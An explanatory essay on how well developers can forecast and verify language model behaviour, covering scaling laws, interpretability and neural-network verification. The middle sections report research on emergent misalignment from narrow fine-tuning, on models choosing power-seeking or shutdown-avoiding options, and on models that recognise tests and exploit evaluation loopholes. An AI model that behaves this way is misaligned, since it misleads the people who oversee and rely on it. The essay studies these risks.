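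The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and forecast the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained all the models in this test on the same mixture of text, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, and chose twelve popular benchmarks. When fitting the formula, they left out any run that scored within five points of chance, so they were not trying to predict when a model would start to do better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues looked at more tasks, compared different training collections, and tried to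 predict task performance from loss rather than from computation. A developer has good reason to trust a short extrapolation when little changes except the amount of computation, but much less reason when the data or the test also changes.

More flexible methods can reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how another network's accuracy will develop, based on its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The predictor's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs some of the accuracy results first, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without any partial results.

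Another approach is to forecast what is possible. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the benchmark score developers could attain with a given budget for a model's initial training, after further training. One badly trained model does not upset the forecast, because it is about what developers could attain. A government that wants to know how dangerous next year's models could be may find this estimate more useful than a guess about one model's average score.

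### Success on a particular task

GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the HumanEval problems. A programmer usually has a particular problem in mind, and this figure, like the average for the imaginary self-driving systems, is little help in predicting whether GPT-4 will solve it.

Knowing how hard a problem is narrows the estimate of how well a model will do on it. OpenAI applied this idea with its six groups, since it could generally expect GPT-4 to do best on the problems that smaller models solved most often. But OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models get larger. Averages can still improve smoothly because gains on other problems offset these declines.

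A model can also estimate whether its own answer is right. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model proposes an answer and then gives a probability that it is true. Only the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did better with this method than with the more usual one of comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. A user could reject answers with a low probability. But the model has to produce the answer first, so the method cannot forecast what the answer will be.

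### Changes in training

Developers who base forecasts on smaller models assume that the large model will be trained in a similar way. They often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, but its effects can be harder to predict.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known example, an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on conversations where the assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as one would expect, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model designed for programming. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment" because training on a narrow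 task leads to behaviour that conflicts with the developers' aims in many unrelated areas.

In two controls, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code and on insecure code that the conversations presented as educational. The broad misbehaviour did not appear in either case, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it, even when the code was vulnerable. The reason the conversation gave for the code seems to have mattered, and someone who only checked the code for errors would have missed that reason.

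Other researchers have found the same effect with very different data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of models exploiting flaws in a reward system among such data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each, for a total of 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

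By late 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) had catalogued 41 sets of fine-tuning data that researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment. Thirty of them pair each harmful answer with a good answer to the same prompt, so a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on the harmful answers and another on the good ones. Any difference between the copies must come from the answers, because the prompts are the same.

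Developers were once surprised that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one area could make it give harmful answers in others. They now know about this risk, but still can't reliably predict whether it will happen to a particular model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 models with public parameters. Only two became misaligned consistently across different random seeds, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models.

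*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise reports that narrow fine-tuning could cause misalignment, but that the result was very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. It suggests that some of the apparent misalignment may come from how researchers construct the data or evaluate the answers, and recommends controlling for factors such as response length. The effect can still be real, but a developer who checked what every example meant could get the forecast wrong because of a feature that seemed irrelevant.

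Attempts to prevent unwanted behaviour have had unexpected results too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a test in which a preventive prompting method made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In another study, three mitigations reduced misaligned answers but made the remaining ones depend on particular cues in the prompt, some of them harmless. A developer who tested only prompts without those cues would think the problem had gone away.

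These experiments may exaggerate how often developers will face such surprises. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data does not realistically represent how companies train their systems, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. But even harmless data can have odd effects. The paper also cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed the identity that a model adopted.

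### Rare failures

Developers can test a fine-tuned model before releasing it, but only on a limited number of queries. If each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing any. With 100,000 queries, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain, and popular models receive billions of queries a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict failures that have not yet appeared in tests. A language model generates tokens partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one another time. The researchers measure the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. This is much more informative than recording whether each answer was safe, because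 two queries may both have produced safe answers even though one is a thousand times more likely to produce the harmful behaviour.

They then look at the most dangerous queries in the test and estimate how much worse the most dangerous query would be in a larger sample. If p is the elicitation probability, they found that −log p for the worst queries tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by roughly the same amount. Suppose that amount is 2:

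| How rare the query is | −log p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

In this example, the worst of 1,000 test queries would produce a harmful answer only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the forecast is that one query among 100,000 will do so more than one time in eight. From the test alone, the developer might reasonably think the model was safe. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten most dangerous queries in a test. They expect this shape because of a theoretical result that the largest values in large samples of many kinds of data follow one of a few standard distributions.

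To test the method, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used a model to write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They used a small set of queries to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous query in a much larger set would be, then compared the forecast with the real result. When they used 900 queries to make predictions about 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

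If a forecast of 1 per cent is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true value could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 10 per cent. Across all tests of the most dangerous query, the new method's typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that assumes the same scores follow a bell curve. The new method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one.

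Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating many answers. But a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

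They also tried the method on harmful actions that nobody had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a health assistant with a certain personality, and then asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Some answers involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it will do when it has real work and tools.

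A more practical test was whether the forecasts could help developers decide which of two models to use to search for dangerous queries. One model wrote better queries, but the other could write more of them for the same cost. The forecasts picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the option that won more often. When one option was more than 100 times better than the other, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

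All these forecasts assume that queries after release will be of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to its answers. Their experiments covered samples at most about a thousand times larger than the test, and a real release may involve a much larger increase. The forecasts are therefore weaker than the statistical bounds that testing can provide when its assumptions hold, although they can reveal dangers too rare for a test of the same size to find.

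A model may also respond differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model answers a query safely in a test but not in real use, the query has a different elicitation probability in each setting, and the developer has measured only the one for tests. Asking more test queries would make that measurement more precise but would not give the probability in real use.

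### Decisions in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out mathematically how much observers can learn about an idealized agent's future decisions by watching its past ones. They assume that the agent has an internal model of how the world works and always picks the decision that this model gives the highest expected score. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed the agent. The observers know the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the scores, but not the internal model.

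Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. A cures one of these two kinds, and B cures both. Of the three kinds with poor blood pressure, each treatment cures one. A has therefore cured 40 per cent of the patients who received it in the past and B has cured 60 per cent, so the system recommends B.

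Now suppose a new drug gives all the patients good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds of patient respond to A or B when their blood pressure is good. The system's internal model might imply that B would cure two of the three and A none, which would mean that B cures 80 per cent of all patients and A 20 per cent. Or it might imply that A would cure all three and B none, which would mean that A cures 80 per cent and B 40. Both models fit everything the observers have seen, but they lead to opposite decisions, so the observers cannot know which treatment the system will choose.

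The past still provides some information. Treatment B is certain to cure the two kinds of patient with naturally good blood pressure, so under any possible model it cures between 40 and 100 per cent of patients. Treatment A cures between 20 and 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so either treatment might cure more patients than the other.

If the new situation had been more common in the past, the ranges would be narrower. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients had always had good blood pressure, and that B cured all of them and A cured none. With the new drug, B would cure at least 80 per cent of all patients and A at most 20 per cent, whatever happened to the rest. The observers could be certain that the system would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes of this kind, observers can rule out a decision if and only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible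 result of some alternative.

Observing the agent in several environments helps, because each one rules out more internal models. But if the observers know that the environment has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have recorded. More computing power would not remove this obstacle, because the record does not contain the information they need.

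Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. In the medical example, B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. If the system's internal model may be slightly wrong about the environment it has seen, the range widens to between −55 and +88. The range also widens if the system may be pursuing a goal that is closely related but not identical to the one people measure. Real language models may not consistently maximize any score, in which case these limits do not apply directly. Unlike the observers in the theorem, developers can also inspect the parameters, which may let them forecast behavior from a model's internal workings.

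### Computation and missing information

Conclusion 5, that programmers cannot predict particular outputs, is consistent with this evidence if it refers to the exact text of a new and difficult answer, which none of these methods is meant to predict. Developers can forecast loss, and they can often forecast average scores if they change little except the amount of computation. They can estimate the risk of rare failures to within about a factor of ten if the queries remain similar, and can sometimes rule out a decision if they know what has changed. They have had much less success in predicting when a new ability will appear, which problem a model will fail on, or how a new kind of training data will affect its behaviour elsewhere.

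In each successful forecast, someone had already measured similar cases. The amount of computation does not explain which forecasts succeeded. GPT-4's original training involved far more arithmetic than fine-tuning a model on insecure code, yet OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from small experiments, while the fine-tuning had unexpected effects in areas that the data did not mention. Where there are no similar cases, a developer can sometimes create them by training a small model on the new data or running the finished model in the new situation, but the developer must first suspect that the change matters.

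## Predicting behaviour from a model's internal workings

With scaling curves and test queries, researchers treat a model as a box with inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside the box and try to work out how they produce the outputs. If they found the method a model uses, they might be able to apply it themselves with much less work than running the model. That would be the shortcut that premise 4 rules out.

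*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes two common tools. A probe is a small program that learns to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes during a run). If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the activations. They might run a model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, save the activations of one component, and copy them into a run about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component helps to cause the answer.

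This partly explains two answers, but it may not be enough to predict a third. The researchers would still not know what the model will output when asked about the Brandenburg Gate, or whether it uses the same component when someone words the question differently. To predict new outputs, they need to know how the component's activations depend on the input, and what else could override them.

### A network that adds on a circle

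Researchers have come closest to a full account with very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than a full turn of 113. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

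Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues studied its parameters and found that it turns each number into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation through ak/113 of a full circle. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it can add two angles x and y with the usual identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

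sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies, and picks the answer with the highest score. For 100 + 50, three of the 113 scores are:

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
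| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

For 37, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate 37 from 45, but the other frequencies separate them clearly. The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer can reach the full score, so a network that followed this method exactly would never make a mistake.

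The network has more than 200,000 parameters, but there is a shortcut for predicting its answer, which takes one addition and at most one subtraction. Someone who knew only the task and the network's test results could have made the same prediction. The reconstruction adds a reason to expect right answers on untested pairs, and it also lets us predict the effects of tampering with the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores should do damage, while removing everything else should not. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, and that keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent.

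The reconstruction was less useful for forecasting when the network would learn to add. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and could see the method forming long before the scores on new pairs jumped. But they knew which frequencies to measure because they had already studied the finished network. They acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

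Networks may also differ in the method they use for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings could change the circuits a network learned, but it argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain how particular frequencies emerge from random starting parameters. It describes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network come to dominate because they happened to start with favourable values. Such an explanation could eventually let a programmer predict features of the trained model from its starting parameters, at least for networks this small.

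### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation of how a network works can sound convincing and still leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations strictly by using them to prove how accurate a network is.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Each network first gives more attention to larger numbers, multiplying the attention by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. So if the input contains one 30 and three 29s, the 30 gets slightly more attention than the 29s put together. The network then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to the attention they receive.

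There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the method can still prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them. Someone who knows how the parts fit together can check far fewer. Take the input 5, 40, 12, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on the simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as 5, 40, 5, 20 and 12, 40, 12, 20, then it is also right on this one. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the whole explanation, including the fact that attention depends mainly on how large a number is:

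| What the proof does | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% (the exact figure) |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Better understanding makes shorter proofs possible, but shorter proofs guarantee less. The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because a short proof replaces parts of the network with approximations and must allow for the worst case in whatever they leave out. More understanding can recover some of the lost guarantee. The proof in the last row uses a technique that exploits how little some parts of the network vary. Without it, the guarantee falls to 34.9 per cent for a proof of about the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade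 explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

The method gives weak guarantees when many small errors could combine. Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of a network's tables of parameters. Each simplification was nearly right, and the errors mostly did not build up in the real network. But the researchers had no short explanation for this, so their proof had to allow for the worst combination and guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that often no such explanation exists. A large model has many more layers in which errors could combine.

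These proofs concern average accuracy over all inputs, so even the tightest guarantee does not identify which answers will be wrong.

### Tracing one answer in a large model

A language model does too many things for its method to be described on one page. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has therefore tried to trace how a model arrives at a single token in reply to a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024.

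The first obstacle is that a single neuron, a unit inside a layer, usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the neurons' combined effect using a much larger set of units, called features. The second network for Haiku has 30 million features, but only around a hundred are active for each token. People can label many features by reading the passages that activate them. For example, a feature that is active mainly in passages about Texas is labelled "Texas".

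The substitute is not accurate enough to stand in for the model. In a test on a smaller model, which left out the easiest prompts, the substitute picked the same next token as the model only about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction for every remaining error. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model, but only for that prompt, because another prompt would need different corrections and attention patterns.

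Next, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its link to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 3, it adds 6 to the total that determines how active "Texas" will be. The resulting map from the words of the prompt to the output is called an attribution graph. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the features and links that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and loses a fifth of what the graph explained. The researchers then group by hand the features with similar meanings.

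For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The graph describes the substitute, so these paths are only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku itself and switched on "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", as the graph implied.

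A model's own account of its method is less reliable. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph computes an approximate sum of 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Although Haiku writes one token at a time, the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they switched on the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70 per cent of cases the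 next line ended with the chosen word.

Someone who reads the features at the line break can narrow down the last word of the next line before the model starts writing that line. They have to run the model on the prompt first, and they can't predict the rest of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the word.

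The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The examples are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but they don't show how often it does.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways the technique fails. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not explain why the model attended to that word, because the researchers took the attention patterns as given. If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph would give no reason to expect "Sally" rather than "Bob". The researchers also predicted the effects of changing a feature fairly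 well for the next few layers, but much less well for layers further on.

### Results from 2026

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public parameters, so more researchers can now check such findings. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares planning across several language models and reports circuits that parallel those in Haiku. If such parallels are common, a researcher who has studied planning in one model will know where to look in another. The paper also discusses experiments in which people nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning to justify it. The answer must have been influencing the model before it wrote the reasoning, so someone who could read the answer from the activations could forecast it before seeing the reasoning.

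*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented in a July 2026 paper. The lens is used to find ideas that a model is ready to put into words, by measuring how much each pattern of activations affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score of the word "France" by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. Patterns with a strong average effect on a word show that the model is poised to use it, even if it never does. The researchers call the set of such patterns the J-space.

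The lens lets a researcher predict more than a single word. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A researcher who finds "France" there can expect Claude's answers on all three to be about France. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Knowing which tasks depend on the J-space therefore helps predict which will fail without it.

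But Anthropic reports that most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. A researcher using the lens may learn what an answer will be about but not how the model will word it. The lens also relies on averages over many contexts, so it can be inaccurate in an unusual one.

### Whether people can use the account

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could become a reliable way to test whether a model has dangerous flaws. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott argued the same year that AI systems are too complex to be reduced to an explanation people can use.

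The small networks support Amodei in one respect, because a network trained on modular addition contained a method that researchers could recognize, which was not guaranteed. Looking inside a model would also be especially valuable where ordinary tests are weakest. For example, a model's activations might show that it is behaving well only because it has recognized a test, the problem that Bengio and colleagues raise.

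Hendrycks and Hiscott can cite the results from larger models as evidence. Nanda and colleagues could describe their network's method in a few equations, but an attribution graph of a larger model's response to one prompt often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links even after pruning. Feature labels can also be misleadingly simple. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so the label "say 'during'" would cover many features that each work only in some contexts.

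The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Amodei's test might detect one dangerous property without giving anyone a usable account of the whole model, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without being able to describe everything happening in the patient's body. Computers could also read accounts that are too long for people, as they do when checking the proofs of Gross and colleagues. But a test for one property detects only that property, and someone has to think of looking for it. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, people will have trouble knowing whether their list of tests is complete.

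A forecasting contest could provide better evidence than chosen examples. One team would have a model's parameters and its activations on past prompts, and another would have only the model's past outputs. Both would predict how the model will behave on new kinds of prompts, including ones designed to make it fail. If the first team did clearly better, and kept its advantage as models grew, the result would support Amodei's view. If the advantage shrank with larger models, or the first team needed ever longer explanations to keep it, the result would support Hendrycks and Hiscott's view.

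### What a short account leaves out

No one-page description can determine every output of every large model. There are far fewer possible one-page descriptions than possible settings of billions of parameters, so many different models must fit the same description, and some of them will give different answers to the same input.

A short account can still cover the rare cases that matter, because it can be complete about one property while ignoring everything else. For example, the statement that the AND perceptron never outputs 1 when x1 is 0.5 or less covers every such input, however unusual.

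Exceptions are harder to summarize. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good description of the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, but an average network gets about 13,000 of its 16.8 million inputs wrong. The researchers found that copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, which may explain some of these errors, and one more sentence could warn that an input such as 3, 1, 5, 2 is riskier than most. But inputs made up entirely of such small numbers are too rare to account for even a fifth of the average error rate. If the other errors have no pattern, a complete description would have to list them all, which would take tens of thousands of numbers.

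Researchers would have to test whether the dangerous exceptions in a large model follow a pattern, but current tools work worst on the inputs that would help them find out. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. When they tried to trace the refusal, almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction for the substitute model's errors, so they could not find out how Haiku had recognized the request.

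## Verifying a system whose outputs cannot be forecast

The researchers could not trace why Haiku refused to write password-stealing software, but they could see that it had refused. Verification does not always require people to forecast or explain outputs, so conclusion 7, that nobody can verify a system whose outputs programmers cannot predict, needs a separate argument.

How to verify such a system depends largely on the requirement. An aircraft manufacturer may need proof that a collision-avoidance system never gives a certain kind of advice. A company with a chatbot may be content to know that its failure rate is below some limit, and a mathematician may only want to know whether one proof is correct.

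### Why no program can check every program

The best-known reasons for pessimism come from computer science. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's output is "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H's output is "never stops", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output says it will do. H is wrong about D, so no program can give the right answer in every case.

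In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a method could decide whether any given program outputs 1 when the input is 0, it could also be used to find out whether a program P stops on an input x. Someone could write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result and then outputs 1. Given the input 0, the new program would output 1 if P stops on x, and nothing if P never stops. Testing the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every P. The proof for other properties is similar.

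These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but not proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program whose only instruction is "output 1" will output 1. The theorems also depend on allowing programs to run forever and use unlimited memory. A network of fixed size carries out a fixed number of operations and then stops. If the length of its inputs and the number of digits in each value are limited, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle run the network on every one.

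The same is true of a language model whose developers limit the length of its prompts and answers. If a model can go on writing forever, or can store unlimited notes and run programs it has written, deciding whether it will ever finish a task can be as hard as the halting problem. But for a single network with bounded inputs, the obstacle to verification is the amount of computation it requires.

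### What a proof about a network costs

Even a very small network can have too many combinations of input values to test one by one. A network with five inputs, each a 32-bit number, has about 1.5 × 10^48 possible combinations. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 10^31 years to finish. Researchers therefore reason about ranges of inputs at once, as in the proof that the AND perceptron never outputs 1 when x1 is 0.5 or less.

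Proving that a network meets a requirement is harder for larger networks because many of their units behave differently above and below a threshold. A common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. One ReLU computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the network outputs their sum. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU can output at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the requirement. If x is 0 or more, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Splitting the problem into these two cases proves the requirement for every x in the range.

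Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may have 2^n. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Here, a solution is an input for which the network breaks the requirement, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

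Finding an input that produces a particular output can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a and b are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when both are false, so one ReLU is enough to compute "a or b". By combining many such parts, someone can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the inputs solve a puzzle with hundreds of conditions. A method that could quickly verify every network could also quickly solve all these puzzles.

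NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the networks people want to verify may be easier. Katz and colleagues' method splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to, and they found it could ignore many ReLUs altogether. They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting every one could produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

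Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the system always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The proofs cover encounters that nobody has simulated or imagined, and nobody had to forecast the advice for each one.

### What verifiers can handle now

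Researchers have compared programs of this kind, called verifiers, in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the requirement held in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 1,182. Its basic method, similar to the one in the two-ReLU example, is to quickly calculate bounds for a whole range of inputs and split the problem when the bounds are too loose.

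The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys rules about when to turn |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

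Mistral Large 3 has almost 5,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, the largest of these networks. The competition's transformers are also much simpler than those in chatbots, because the people who proposed them cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

Verifying the sentence classifier comes closest to verifying a chatbot. One version is meant to recognize users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier labels those numbers. The researchers generated different wordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. But other wordings may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

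Many of the image problems have a similar limit. Each proof covers only one picture and slightly altered versions of it, so it does not show that the network will label a new photograph correctly. While preparing one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen tested a network that labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 per cent of the images that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. It ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent, even with 1,000 seconds for each image.

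Verifiers can also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so an input very close to a boundary may break the requirement on one machine and not on another.

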